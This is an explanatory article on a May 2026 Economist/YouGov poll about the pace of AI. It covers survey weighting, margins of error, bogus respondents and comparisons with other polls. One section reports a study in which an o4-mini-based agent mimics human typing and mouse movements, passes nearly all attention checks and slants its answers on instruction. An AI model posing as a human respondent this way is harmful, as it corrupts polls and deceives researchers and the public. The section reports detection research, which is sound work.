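# The May 2026 Economist/YouGov poll in which 71% of Americans said AI is moving too fast

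## The poll and its four questions on AI

On 9–11 May 2026 the polling company YouGov asked 1,549 adult US citizens about the pace of artificial intelligence (AI), and 71% said it was moving too fast. Another 27% thought the pace was right, and 2% thought it was too slow. The question was one of four on AI in the Economist/YouGov poll, a weekly online survey that YouGov runs for the British news magazine *The Economist*. Almost two-thirds of respondents thought it unlikely that AI would bring economic gains for everyone. Pessimists about its long-term effect on society outnumbered optimists by two to one.

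### The series and the May edition

The Economist/YouGov series is old for an online poll. Economist/YouGov (2009), a set of results from November of that year, includes ratings of Hillary Clinton, Nancy Pelosi and Sarah Palin, and of Barack Obama's honesty, in a format similar to that of the 2026 editions. *The Economist* sponsors the poll and YouGov does the fieldwork. Respondents come from YouGov's opt-in panel of people who have signed up to take surveys, and they answer online. The poll is meant to represent U.S. citizens aged 18 and over, so "Americans" in the write-ups excludes residents who are not citizens.

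YouGov repeats some questions often enough to chart trends, and it keeps a page of those charts. Other subjects appear only in some editions. The next edition (YouGov, 2026), run on 15–18 May, included questions on prices, Social Security and the country's standing in the world. YouGov (2026) asked about AI again at the end of the month, with a similar question about pace, and 65% said AI was advancing too quickly.

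In the edition of 9–11 May, AI was a small part of a long and mostly political questionnaire. The results document, Economist/YouGov (2026), has 63 numbered questions, the last 18 of which cover respondents' party, age, income, religion and other personal details. Thirteen of the other 45 name Donald Trump. The rest cover topics including the war with Iran, the death penalty, marijuana, guns, immigration, the drawing of congressional districts, the economy and the coming midterm elections. The AI questions are numbers 28 to 31, between one on affirmative action and one on whether voting is an effective way to have a voice in government.

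No other published question mentions AI. YouGov notes that it left two questions out of the document but doesn't give their subjects. In question 40, respondents chose their most important issue from a list of fifteen that did not include AI. Inflation and prices came first with 31%, followed by jobs and the economy with 15%. The poll therefore records people's views on AI when asked, but doesn't measure how important they consider it compared with issues such as prices.

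YouGov's newsletter on the poll, *Trump's approval falls to Biden levels, AI concern remains high* (2026), led with the president's ratings (36% approved of his performance, 58% disapproved) and then covered AI.

### What YouGov asked

The table gives the four questions and every answer on offer, with the core of each question in YouGov's own words.

| No. | What YouGov asked | Answers |
|---|---|---|
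| 28 | How respondents felt about "the pace at which AI is advancing" | 71% too fast; 27% at the right pace; 2% too slowly |
| 29 | How likely they thought it that "AI will create economic gains that benefit everyone" | Likely: 8% very, 28% somewhat. Unlikely: 24% slightly, 39% very |
| 30 | How worried they were about "AI replacing jobs that you and your family depend upon" | Worried: 25% very, 26% somewhat, 25% slightly. Not worried at all: 24% |
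| 31 | Whether, overall, they were optimistic or pessimistic about "the long-term impact of AI on society" | 51% pessimistic; 25% optimistic; 24% not sure |

The pace question is the bluntest of the four. It has no "not sure" option, so respondents without a view still had to say the pace was too fast, too slow or right. If people saw the questions in the printed order, though, they judged the pace of AI before YouGov mentioned jobs or the sharing of gains, so those subjects could not have influenced their answers.

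The word "everyone" sets a high bar in Question 29. A respondent might expect AI to make most people richer and still think it unlikely to benefit everyone. The scale is also slightly lopsided, since the mild answer is "somewhat" on the likely side and "slightly" on the unlikely side.

On jobs, respondents split almost equally among four answers, three of which express some worry. Counting all three, 76% are worried, while counting only the two strongest gives 51%. Both figures are accurate, but readers need to know which answers are included. The question also covers the livelihood of the respondent's family, so a retired person could answer "very worried" because of a daughter's job.

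Only the last question let respondents avoid taking a side, and about a quarter did. YouGov's terms "AI pessimist" and "AI optimist" refer only to answers to that question. An AI pessimist is someone who said they were pessimistic about AI's long-term impact on society, and they may well use a chatbot every day.

None of the four questions, as printed, explains what AI is, though other pollsters do explain it. Interviewers for Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a telephone poll from March, first told people that the technology lets computers do things humans typically do, such as creating text and images or making decisions. YouGov's respondents relied on their own understanding of the term, so one may have been thinking of a chatbot and another of a nearby data center or layoffs in the news.

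### Toplines, crosstabs and rounding

The percentages in the table are toplines, meaning the share of the whole sample that gave each answer. Crosstabs break the same answers down by group, such as age, party or income. The 71% figure for AI moving too fast is a topline, while the figures for Democrats (77%) and Republicans (68%) come from the crosstabs, so each rests on only part of the sample. YouGov publishes toplines and crosstabs as separate documents, and YouGov (2026) links to both from its summary of the edition. The crosstab report is much longer, and the one for an August 2025 poll starts with a list of tables, one for each question (Economist/YouGov, 2025).

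YouGov rounds its toplines to whole numbers, which is why the answers to question 29 add up to 99%. This is common enough that the Pew Research Center (2026) heads its own toplines with a warning that rows and columns may not come to 100%. Rounding matters most for small figures. The 2% who found AI too slow could be anything from 1.5% to just under 2.5%, so a ratio based on that figure would be unreliable.

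Rounding also explains why YouGov's article on the AI results put the share who thought universal gains unlikely at 64%, while an almost identical sentence in its newsletter put it at 63%. Suppose, with invented decimals, that the four exact shares were 8.2, 28.2, 24.3 and 39.3, which add up to 100. Rounded, they become 8, 28, 24 and 39, which add up to 99. The last two are the "unlikely" answers. Their exact sum is 63.6, which rounds to 64%, but adding their rounded values gives 63%.

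The unrounded figures are unpublished, but the toplines put the combined "unlikely" share between 63% and 64%. "Very likely" can be at most 8.5% and "somewhat likely" at most 28.5%, or 37% together, which leaves at least 63% for "unlikely". "Slightly unlikely" can be at most 24.5% and "very unlikely" at most 39.5%, or 64% together.

The 64% figure fits YouGov's usual practice better than the newsletter's 63%, because YouGov evidently combines the answers before rounding them. Elsewhere in the toplines, 20% strongly approve and 17% somewhat approve of Trump's performance, but the printed total is 36%. Similarly, 44% strongly oppose and 12% somewhat oppose the war with Iran, but the printed total is 55%. The newsletter's 63% appears to come from adding the printed figures.

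This doesn't explain every one-point gap. In the toplines, 73% call partisan gerrymandering (drawing districts to favor one party) a major problem, while YouGov's summary gives 74%. "Major problem" was a single answer, so the gap can't come from adding answers together. A small revision of the data between the write-up and the final tables would explain it, and could also explain the AI discrepancy. These gaps don't matter in substance, since the full sample has a margin of error of 3.5 percentage points either way. A journalist who writes either 63% or 64% has copied YouGov correctly.

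### AI in American life in spring 2026

By the time of the poll, a large part of the public had used AI. Pew Research Center's *About half of U.S. adults now use AI chatbots* (2026) reports that 49% of US adults said in February that they used chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Copilot, compared with 33% in 2024 on a slightly different question. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reports that about a quarter of Americans were daily users and one in ten had turned to a chatbot for emotional support. In a March Quinnipiac University poll, 51% said they had used AI to research a topic, up from 37% a year before, but only 21% thought they could trust what it produced most or almost all of the time.

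People also encountered AI through the construction of data centers, the warehouses full of servers on which it runs. Technology companies were building them at an unprecedented pace, Mathur and Sharma (2026) reported for NPR that April in *Data centers are expensive, unpopular*. Residents complained of noise, pollution, water use and higher electricity bills. In Festus, Missouri, four council members who had supported a $6 billion project lost their seats. Maine's Democratic-controlled legislature approved a pause on most data center construction, and Florida's Republican governor argued for regulation. Some places wanted data centers for the money. Louisiana's economic development agency expected nearly $1 billion in tax revenue over five years from a single Meta project, and a rural community in Georgia that had lost 70% of its tax base was trying to attract a data center.

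Employers gave AI as the reason for 21,490 of the 83,387 job cuts they announced in April, or 26%, according to Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report* (2026), a monthly tally from a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs. AI topped the list of reasons for the second month running. These are the employers' own explanations, and CBS News' *AI emerges as a top cause of layoffs* noted that some skeptics doubt AI is the sole cause. Total announced cuts for January to April were half those of a year earlier, though about nine-tenths of that fall came from government, which had cut jobs on a huge scale in early 2025. Public discussion of layoffs was gloomier than these totals, and some of it came from executives. Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, explained in *The Wall Street Journal* how he had chosen 1,100 people to lay off. According to Semafor's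 *We need a new AI vocabulary*, he spared those who build and sell products and cut deeply among accountants, lawyers, marketers and middle managers.

Two items often cited with YouGov's 71% come from other sources. In a March poll, Quinnipiac University found that 51% of Americans think AI is developing faster than they expected, a figure that happens to match the share of pessimists in YouGov's poll. The phrase "AI hate wave" comes from the headline of Axios' *An AI hate wave is here* (2026), a news article of 17 May that cited the YouGov poll among other evidence. Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*, which came out in the same week as YouGov's results, also reports a figure of 71%, but for the share of Americans who would oppose an AI data center near their home.

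## How YouGov turns volunteers into a national estimate

To estimate a figure for all adult citizens, YouGov picks volunteers from its opt-in panel who resemble the population, then counts some of their answers more heavily than others. The alternative is a probability-based panel, which people can't volunteer to join. A research organization instead picks addresses at random and invites the people who live there.

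### From the panel to 1,549 respondents

YouGov starts by drawing a random sample from the 2019 American Community Survey, a very large yearly survey by the US Census Bureau. The sample is stratified by gender, age, race, education, region and voter registration, which means YouGov splits the list into groups and takes a set number from each so that no group ends up short by chance. The people in this sample never see the questionnaire. YouGov uses them as a template for the mix of people the poll needs, then fills it with volunteers from its own panel.

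After screening, 1,953 people started the May survey and 181 gave up partway. YouGov then removed 22 people who finished in under five minutes, 5 who failed attention checks (easy questions that catch people who aren't reading) and 135 for "data quality control", a term it doesn't explain. These 162 removals were 9% of the 1,772 people who finished, and they left 1,610. YouGov says the results are based on those 1,610 people, but it also puts the number of respondents at 1,549 and doesn't account for the other 61.

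### How weighting changes a result

A respondent's weight is the number of people they count as. In an invented example, a pollster interviews 100 people and only 10 are under 30, although people under 30 make up 20% of the population.

| Age group | Respondents | Share of population | Weight of each person | Answered "too fast" | Weighted "too fast" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30 | 10 | 20% | 2.00 | 5 | 10 |
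| 30 and over | 90 | 80% | 0.89 | 72 | 64 |
| Total | 100 | 100% | | 77 | 74 |

Young people's share of the sample is half what it should be, so each young respondent's answers count twice. This weighting alone lowers the published figure from 77% to 74%.

YouGov weights its sample on many traits at once: gender, age, race, education, region, turnout and presidential vote in 2020 and 2024, party identification and voter registration. The demographic targets come from the 2019 census survey. The target for the 2024 vote is 48% for Kamala Harris and 50% for Donald Trump. The toplines match this target, since 31% of the weighted sample voted for Harris and 32% for Trump, or 48% and 50% of those who voted.

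Party identification needs more care because people change parties. YouGov uses the answer each panel member gave around 8 November 2024 and weights the sample so that those answers match the estimated split at the time, 31% Democratic and 33% Republican. Weighting current answers to the 2024 split would hide any real change since then.

Some pollsters add a further step. For a university poll, UMass Lowell (2026) combined its matched respondents with the template and used a statistical model to estimate how likely each person was to belong to the template, based on traits such as age, education and home ownership. It sorted people into ten bands by that probability and weighted the bands to their proper sizes. Finally, it adjusted the weights to match the 2024 vote and combinations of gender, age, race and education. The Economist/YouGov documents don't go into that much detail.

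The May sample needed heavy weighting. Registered voters made up 91% of respondents (1,410 of 1,549) but only 74% of the weighted sample. If both figures use the same definition of "registered", the other 139 respondents represent 26% of adult citizens, and each counts on average as 2.9 people. Individual weights range from 0.052 to 6.612, so the person with the largest weight counts 127 times as much as the person with the smallest, and could alone move a topline result by 0.4 percentage points.

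### Working out the margin of error

For a simple random sample, the margin of error at 95% confidence is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share giving an answer and n is the number of people. It is largest when p is one-half, and pollsters usually quote that maximum. For 1,549 people the maximum is 2.5 points, but YouGov reports 3.5.

Weighting adds the extra point to the margin of error. When a few people count for a lot, the result depends more on who those few happen to be. A standard approximation divides the sample size by 1 plus the square of the weights' standard deviation (when the average weight is one). YouGov gives that deviation as 0.989, so the divisor, known as the design effect, is 1.98. Dividing 1,549 by it gives an effective sample size of about 783. A simple random sample of 783 people has a margin of 3.5 points, matching YouGov's figure. Starting from 1,610 people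 would give 3.4, so YouGov evidently used the smaller count.

Weighting cut the poll's precision by about half. The margin for registered voters is smaller than for the full sample, at 3.2 points, even though there are fewer of them, because leaving out the 139 heavily weighted people makes the weights more even. The next week's Economist/YouGov poll also had 1,549 respondents, and its margin was 3.3 points. Weighting also reduces the precision of probability-based panels, though often by less. Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) asked 1,320 adults about AI that summer, with a design effect of 1.67 and a margin of 3.48 points, so it matched YouGov's precision with 229 fewer people.

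For the 71% itself the formula gives slightly less than the headline margin, about 3.2 points, or a range of 68% to 74%.

Groups within the sample have much wider margins. Under-30s make up 20% of the weighted sample, equivalent to about 310 people, though YouGov may have surveyed fewer and given their answers more weight. With 310 people and the same design effect as the full sample, the effective sample size is 157 and the margin is about 8 points. If only 220 answered, the margin would be about 9 points. In the poll, 64% of under-30s said "too fast", but the true share could easily be in the high fifties or around 70%.

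All of these calculations treat the weighted volunteers as if they were a random sample who answered honestly, so they account only for random sampling error.

### Careless and false answers

YouGov had a public failure on this point in Britain, two months before the May poll. In April 2025 the Bible Society, a Christian charity, published *The Quiet Revival*, a report based on two YouGov surveys in England and Wales. The report said that monthly churchgoing among 18- to 24-year-olds had risen from 4% in 2018 to 16% in 2024, according to Christianity Daily. The 2024 survey had more than 13,000 respondents, according to The Daily Declaration, so its margin of error was very small. But the British Social Attitudes survey, which samples the public at random, found no such rise. Its figures for churchgoing Christians aged 18 to 34, cited by Pew Research Center, were 8% in 2018 and 6% in 2024.

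The Bible Society repeatedly asked YouGov about the data over 15 months and was reassured each time, according to its statement in Anglican Church League's *Bible Society in the UK withdraws The Quiet Revival report* (2026). YouGov then found that significant parts of its quality controls had not been working during the 2024 survey because of human error. The Tablet's *Bible Society pulls flawed ‘Quiet Revival’ report* explains that those controls should have excluded people outside the UK, people taking the survey twice and people answering at random. Church Times' *Bible Society says its Quiet Revival report was based on a ‘faulty’* (2026) reported that the charity withdrew its report and that YouGov's chief executive, Stephan Shakespeare, apologized and took "full responsibility".

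The American poll's list of removals suggests that at least some controls were in use in May 2026, but it can't show how many false answers got past them.

Pew has tried to measure that in opt-in surveys generally. *Assessing the Risks to Online Polls From Bogus Respondents* (2020) compared more than 60,000 interviews from six online sources and judged about 4% to 7% of opt-in respondents to be bogus, against about 1% in panels recruited by address. The bogus respondents tended to pick positive answers whatever the question, rather than answering at random, which pushes results in one direction instead of canceling out.

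The problem is worst among respondents who say they are young. In a 2022 Pew experiment, 12% of opt-in respondents under 30 said they were licensed to operate a nuclear submarine. Pew's 2024 article on that experiment also discussed a December 2023 Economist/YouGov poll in which 20% of adults under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. When Pew asked its own randomly recruited panel about the same statement, 3% of adults under 30 agreed. The May poll belongs to the same Economist/YouGov series, so any surprising result for its youngest group deserves some suspicion, particularly a positive one.

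It is still unclear how much pollsters can do about this. *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (Mercer, 2026), a Pew study from August, found that removing bogus respondents generally improves the data but that no single method reliably solves the problem. Many bogus respondents are ordinary people who want the fee. The psychologist Leib Litman traced a global trade in which people swap tips on getting into surveys and buy and sell worker accounts, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*. Many of the respondents researchers took for bots turned out to be people in other countries with limited English.

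### AI programs that fill in surveys

For *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) built a program that uses OpenAI's o4-mini model to take online surveys without human help. One part reads each page and enters the answers, imitating human reading times, mouse movements and typing errors. The other part decides what to answer, based on an invented person's age, sex, race, education, income and state. It remembers its earlier answers to stay consistent.

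Westwood gave the AI respondent 20 standard attention checks, 300 times each, with a new invented person every time. It failed 10 of the 6,000 trials, a pass rate of 99.8%. It also declined 97.7% of the time when given tasks meant to catch machines by being too hard for people, such as writing code in the old programming language FORTRAN or reciting the Constitution. When told to favor one party but still report its own affiliation accurately, it gave slanted answers on Trump and the 2028 election while still reporting its assigned affiliation.

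Westwood then calculated that it would take between 10 and 52 such programs to change which candidate led in each of seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 presidential campaign. The polls averaged about 1,600 respondents.

This shows what a program can do once it is inside a survey. Westwood acknowledges that an attacker would first need accounts on the panel, and the pollster would have to select them. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) emphasize this limitation in *Reply to Westwood*. They distinguish between a person using a chatbot to help with answers, a program completing a survey from a link that someone gives it, and a program remaining undetected in a managed panel for months. They argue that Westwood demonstrated the second, and that nobody in this area of research has tested the third, where the company can check devices, account histories and patterns across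 many surveys. They also object that Westwood withheld the code. *PNAS*, which had published Westwood's paper, rejected their letter. One of the letter's five authors works for Prolific, a company that sells access to survey-takers, and another used to advise it.

Two attempts to count AI answers in real survey data came out in 2026. Prolific paid for one, which Retraction Watch described in *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*. Its detection tool flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, but about 16% of 400 responses from Amazon's Mechanical Turk. The flagged answers were poor and inconsistent, and looked more like the work of old-fashioned scripts than of chatbots. Westwood, who had declined to join the study, objected that outsiders can't check the tool.

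Outsiders can check the other count, because the researchers posted their data and materials online. In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) tried 12 detection tests on a range of AI programs and on 211 people they watched in person. They kept the five tests that best separated people from programs. Among the people, 2.4% failed at least one of the five. Across seven online platforms, the failure rate ranged from 6% at Prolific to 41% at Mechanical Turk, with most of the others between about 9% and 20%. Some of those failures will be people pasting in text or looking things up. A program that an expert designed with full knowledge of the tests passed every test it tried to beat, but each run cost $6.23 for a survey that paid $1.

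YouGov's panel was not among the seven, so these results don't give a rate for it. But the range shows that the rate depends heavily on which company runs the panel.

Fake respondents could change who leads in a close election poll, but they alone can't plausibly have produced a majority as large as the one in May, though they could have moved it by a few points. Suppose the 1,549 respondents had equal weights. If every fake answered "too fast", about 650 respondents, or 42% of the sample, would have to be fake for genuine opinion to be evenly split. If 7% were fake, the top of Pew's range, the genuine figure would be 69% if all of them answered "too fast" and 76% if none did.

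### Could the panel lean for or against AI?

Volunteers who answer honestly can still differ from the public. YouGov's members are comfortable taking surveys online, which might make them friendlier to AI than most people. Or they might be warier, if they earn money from small online tasks that AI can now do. Weighting corrects such differences only to the extent that the traits used in the weights account for them, and YouGov doesn't weight by internet use, occupation or experience with AI. If its retired Republicans are keener on technology than other retired Republicans, their answers will still skew the result.

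YouGov's general defense is that it controls its own panel. Its chief executive argues in *Reality Report* (Shakespeare, 2026) that much of the industry has driven good participants away by treating them badly, and that YouGov built its panel to avoid this. The piece came out two months before the company admitted the British fault. YouGov can also point to its record in elections, the only times a poll can be checked against a full count. The polling site FiveThirtyEight ranked YouGov among the top US pollsters in 2024, though some of YouGov's polls have missed by a wide margin. The last Economist/YouGov poll of 2020 had Joe Biden 10 points ahead, and he won by 4.5. Most polls that year also overstated his lead.

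That record is only indirect evidence of how accurate polls about AI are. A pollster can correct a sample that has too many Democrats by weighting it to the last election result, but there is no official count of people who think AI is moving too fast.

The closest thing to a check is a poll from a panel recruited differently. NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago, runs AmeriSpeak, a probability-based panel, meaning that its members are recruited at random. It interviews them by phone as well as online, so people who avoid the internet can take part. Many of those invited never join, and those who do may differ from the rest, but random recruitment keeps out people who go looking for surveys to fill in. *Public opinion trends in American society*, a 2026 paper on survey methods, argues that AI is a greater threat to panels it can sign up for, and that members of probability-based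 panels tend to take fewer surveys, which makes them less like professional respondents.

*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a September AmeriSpeak poll of 2,140 adults, with a margin of error of 2.9 points, in which 64% thought AI was developing too quickly. YouGov had found 65% at the end of May. The polls were four months apart and used different wording, so the match could be partly luck. A bias of three or four points could easily go unnoticed within their margins of error, but a bias of 15 points would be hard to miss unless opinion had shifted by a similar amount over the summer.

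Zhang and colleagues ended their survey by asking how ethical it is to use AI to complete surveys. It was rated as more ethical in responses that failed their tests for AI use (2.47 on average) than in those that passed (1.04). This was only one narrow question, and the platforms weren't YouGov's. But if AI programs are also less worried than people about the pace of AI, any that got into the May poll would have made the 71% too low.

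## What "too fast" measures, and how other polls compare

The 71% depends on the question as well as the sample. YouGov's early May question didn't specify a kind of AI or a standard of speed, and it had no "not sure" option. In 2026 polls by four other pollsters, between 44% and 64% of respondents said AI was moving too fast. YouGov itself got 65% three weeks later. Much of the variation comes from differences in the wording and answer options.

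### Too fast for what?

"Advancing" can mean that AI models are becoming more capable, that employers and schools are adopting them, or that data centers are being built. Some pollsters ask a narrower question. *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* (Fox News, 2026) reports that Fox asked registered voters in January about the *use* of AI in the United States. Someone who thinks chatbots are improving at a sensible rate but that her employer has adopted them recklessly could consistently answer "the right pace" to YouGov and "too quickly" to Fox.

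"Too fast" also implies that something else isn't keeping up, and respondents decide for themselves what that is. For some it is work. In *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, Ortutay and Sanders (2026) spoke to Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota who could picture self-driving trucks running on Interstate 35 around the clock, and Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah who was frustrated that the president opposed regulating AI companies. Both worry about AI, but a law regulating AI companies might satisfy Stewart without protecting Theusch's job.

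Journalists sometimes supply their own account of what AI is moving too fast for. Two writers at RealClearPolling, a site that collects polls, read the Fox result differently within three weeks. Bevan (2026), in *To AI or Not To AI?*, took it as a sign of "healthy skepticism and heightened anxiety" about AI's progress. Draeger (2026), in *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence*, wrote that voters think AI is moving too fast for the government to regulate it properly. Fox asked about pace and regulation in separate questions, and neither question linked the two. On pace, 59% said "too quickly", and 63% had little or no confidence in the federal government's ability to regulate AI. These totals guarantee only that at least 22% of voters gave both answers.

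People who say "too fast" may also be worried about safety. In a September poll by the Associated Press and NORC (AP-NORC), about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. That concern could cover anything from a faulty medical chatbot to the end of humanity. At the end of May, YouGov asked about the most extreme of these fears, using a statement adapted from the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky: if anybody builds an artificial superintelligence (AI that would far exceed human ability in nearly all fields), everyone on Earth will die. Only 22% agreed, half disagreed and the rest weren't sure. Even if everyone who agreed also thought AI was advancing too quickly, they would make up only about a third of the people who thought so. Most people who say "too fast" therefore don't firmly believe that AI will kill everyone, though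 many may have milder fears about safety.

Some of the answers may have little to do with AI. Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026) reports that 57% of Americans think the world is moving too fast for them to keep up. People who feel that way will probably feel it about AI too, whatever AI companies or Congress do.

People can say AI is moving "too fast" and still be fairly hopeful about it. In YouGov's poll at the end of May, 65% said AI was advancing too quickly, and 65% agreed with a line from Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, that AI will open up new ways of doing things that we can't yet imagine. At least 30% of respondents must have given both answers. Only 35% expected AI to affect them personally for the worse, so at least 30% must have thought it too quick without expecting any harm to themselves, though these could be largely the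 same people. Respondents could also call AI too fast without thinking it is already very capable, as 43% thought it reasons worse than humans and 17% thought it reasons better.

One remedy is to survey people by having them speak their answers. Slingshot Strategies' *Americans on AI, In Their Own Words* presents such a survey and argues that a multiple-choice question reduces people's worries and mixed feelings to a single data point. The firm was promoting its own method, but the criticism fits the pace question well. Still, the question's vagueness allows it to include people with very different complaints, some of whom a narrower question would miss. It measures general unease about speed reasonably well but reveals little about what would relieve that unease, and an answer of "too fast" doesn't establish that the respondent wants anyone to slow AI down.

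### YouGov's follow-up at the end of May

From 29 May to 1 June, YouGov asked 1,604 adult citizens a new version of the question: "Do you think AI is advancing too quickly or too slowly?" YouGov's write-up gave three percentages, 65%, 22% and 1%. The Economist/YouGov toplines show that the remaining 12% chose "Don't know", which was an option this time.

| Answer | 9–11 May | 29 May–1 June | Change in points | 29 May–1 June, rebased |
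|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too fast (May), too quickly (June) | 71% | 65% | −6 | 74% |
| Right pace (May), about the right pace (June) | 27% | 22% | −5 | 25% |
| Too slowly | 2% | 1% | −1 | 1% |
| Don't know | Not offered | 12% | +12 | Left out |

The six-point fall is probably not due to chance alone, because it exceeds the margin of error on the difference between the two polls. That margin is 1.96 × √(a² + b²), where a and b are the standard errors of the two results (a standard error is the typical size of a sampling miss). Both polls have a headline margin of 3.5 points, which corresponds to an effective sample size of about 780. That gives a standard error of 1.6 points for the 71% and 1.7 for the 65%, so the margin on the difference is 4.6 points. Because the published results are rounded, the unrounded gap could be as small as five points, which is still larger than the margin.

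The difference between the May result and the later one could not easily be chance, even though their ranges overlap (67.5% to 74.5% for May and 61.5% to 68.5% for the later poll). For the two true figures to meet in the overlap, both polls would need to have missed by nearly their full margin in opposite directions, which is much less likely than either miss alone.

So something other than sampling error probably lowered the figure. A change in opinion about AI would be an unlikely explanation, because all three answers lost support. If people had become more relaxed about the pace of AI in those three weeks, more of them should have called it about right, but that answer fell five points, almost as much as "too quickly". The three losses add up to 12 points, the same as the share who said "don't know".

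One way to compare the two polls is to drop the people who gave no opinion and recalculate the percentages among everyone else. For the later poll, that gives 65 ÷ (65 + 22 + 1), or 74%. On that basis, the share saying "too quickly" was three points *higher* than in early May, a difference well within sampling error.

Rebasing assumes that the people who said "don't know" would, if pressed, divide in the same way as those who had an opinion, with about three-quarters saying "too quickly". There is no particular reason to expect this, since a person with no view who has to choose may well prefer the mild answer in the middle. Depending on how the 12% who said "don't know" answered under pressure, the figure for "too quickly" could have been anywhere from 65% to 77%. The early May result of 71% is halfway between the two.

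That halfway position suggests roughly how undecided people answer when a poll doesn't offer an undecided option. If opinion didn't change between the polls, about half of the undecided chose "too fast" in early May and most of the others chose "the right pace". The undecided would then be less worried than everyone else, and the rebased 74% would be slightly too high. This estimate is shaky because a few points of sampling error in either poll would change the split a lot.

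The questions differed in more than the "Don't know" option. The later one named both directions, "too quickly or too slowly", while the earlier one named neither. One poll offered the answer "about the right pace" and the other "the right pace". The first is slightly broader and should have attracted more people, but it attracted fewer. The preceding question also changed, from one about affirmative action in early May to one about whether AI can think and reason better than humans, which may have led some respondents to picture AI at its clumsiest. To measure the effect of the "Don't know" option alone, YouGov would have to split one sample at random and offer the option to only one half. It didn't do that, and in its write-up it was careful to call the May item only "a similar question" and not to report a fall.

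Still, the early May poll suggests that many people would have chosen "not sure" if the question about AI's pace had offered it, since 24% of the same respondents chose that answer when asked about AI's long-term impact.

### Six readings from five pollsters

The table compares YouGov's two results with the four from other organizations. The polling firm Public First conducted the April poll, which Politico reported in *Americans uneasy with AI, crypto even as they spend big on midterms* (2026). Question wording is exact where quoted and paraphrased elsewhere. The rebased shares use the published whole numbers, so they could be off by a point.

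| Poll and dates (2026) | Respondents and mode | Question | Too fast / about right / too slow | No opinion | "Too fast", rebased |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News, 23–26 January | 1,005 registered voters, by phone or online after a text message | Pace of the use of AI in the US | 59 / 33 / 6 | About 2 | 60% |
| Pew Research Center, 17–23 February | 5,119 adults from a randomly recruited panel, online or by phone | "Do you think artificial intelligence (AI) is advancing..." | 63 / 19 / 2 | 16 | 75% |
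| Politico, April | Americans surveyed by Public First | Whether AI is developing too quickly | 44 / not given / not given | Not given | Unknown |
| Economist/YouGov, 9–11 May | 1,549 adult citizens from an opt-in panel, online | "How do you feel about the pace at which AI is advancing?" | 71 / 27 / 2 | Not offered | 71% |
| Economist/YouGov, 29 May–1 June | 1,604 adult citizens from an opt-in panel, online | "Do you think AI is advancing too quickly or too slowly?" | 65 / 22 / 1 | 12 | 74% |
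| AP-NORC, 24–28 September | 2,140 adults from a randomly recruited panel, online or by phone | Pace at which AI technology in the US is developing | 64 / 27 / 8 | About 1 | 65% |

Pew's question in February and YouGov's at the end of May were the most similar in wording. Both asked whether AI was "advancing" too quickly or too slowly, and both offered "about the right pace" and a way to give no opinion. Nearly the same share answered "too quickly" in each poll, 63% in Pew's and 65% in YouGov's, or 75% and 74% after rebasing. Because Pew recruits its panel at random, the similar results are further evidence that YouGov's volunteers aren't much more worried about AI than the public.

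Pew also varied the order of the answers, because people tend to favor whatever comes first. According to its questionnaire (Pew Research Center, 2026), some respondents saw "too quickly" at the top of the list and others saw "too slowly". YouGov's toplines don't show that it did the same. Only 1% or 2% chose "too slowly" in the YouGov polls, so the order can't have had much effect on which answer won, but it could have swayed a few undecided people.

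AP-NORC's 64% is even closer to YouGov's 65%, but this is partly a coincidence. Ortutay and Sanders report that AP-NORC's respondents split 64%, 27% and 8%, which leaves only about 1% who gave no opinion. The fairer comparison is therefore with YouGov's early May poll, in which everyone had to choose. The gap between those two polls is seven points, and sampling error would explain only about four of them, so something else must also separate the polls.

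One possible explanation for the difference is the phrase "in the U.S." Fox and AP-NORC both asked specifically about AI in the United States, and they found the largest shares for "too slow", 6% and 8%, compared with 1% or 2% for questions that named no country. Mentioning the United States may remind people of the race with China, which President Trump has given as a reason not to slow down, and those who worry about falling behind may then answer "too slow". This is a guess, since the polls differ in other ways, but it would explain both the higher "too slow" figures and the lower "too fast" ones.

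Fox's result shows how much can depend on the treatment of people without a view. Fox and Pew polled within a month of each other and got similar shares for "too quickly", 59% and 63%. When people who weren't sure are excluded, the figures become 60% and 75%, and opinion is unlikely to have moved that far in a few weeks. The main difference is that a third of Fox's voters thought the pace was about right, compared with 19% of Pew's adults. Another 16% of Pew's respondents weren't sure, and adding them to the 19% gives 35%, close to Fox's figure. Undecided people in the Fox poll seem to have mostly chosen the middle answer.

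YouGov's two polls suggested that the undecided split more evenly, with about half choosing "too fast". If Pew's undecided split the same way, its 63% would become 71%, the same as YouGov's figure from early May. Fox also polled registered voters, who aren't a cross-section of adults, and asked about use, so its result is weaker evidence on this point than a comparison within one panel. In either case, the undecided probably lean toward "too fast" less than rebasing assumes, so the rebased figures are best read as upper estimates of what a poll without a "not sure" option would find.

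Pew Research Center's chart *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) shows a figure of 63% for all adults, which the title fairly rounds up to two-thirds. Among those with an opinion, the figure is three-quarters.

### Why Politico's figure is so low

Politico's April result, 44%, is 15 points below the next lowest. Politico called it a "plurality", meaning the most common answer but less than half. The story doesn't give the shares for the other answers, so the cause of the low figure isn't certain, but the rest of the polling suggests that a large group answered "don't know".

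In the same survey, 41% thought special interest groups have too much influence over politics, 23% thought they have the right amount, 12% thought they have too little, and the other 24% gave another answer or none. An earlier Politico poll, which Draeger describes, asked about a new data center in the respondent's area. In that poll, 37% were in favor, 28% were against, and 35% took neither side. E&E News' *What do people know about data centers*, part of the same polling project, reported that many respondents admitted they didn't know much about the facilities.

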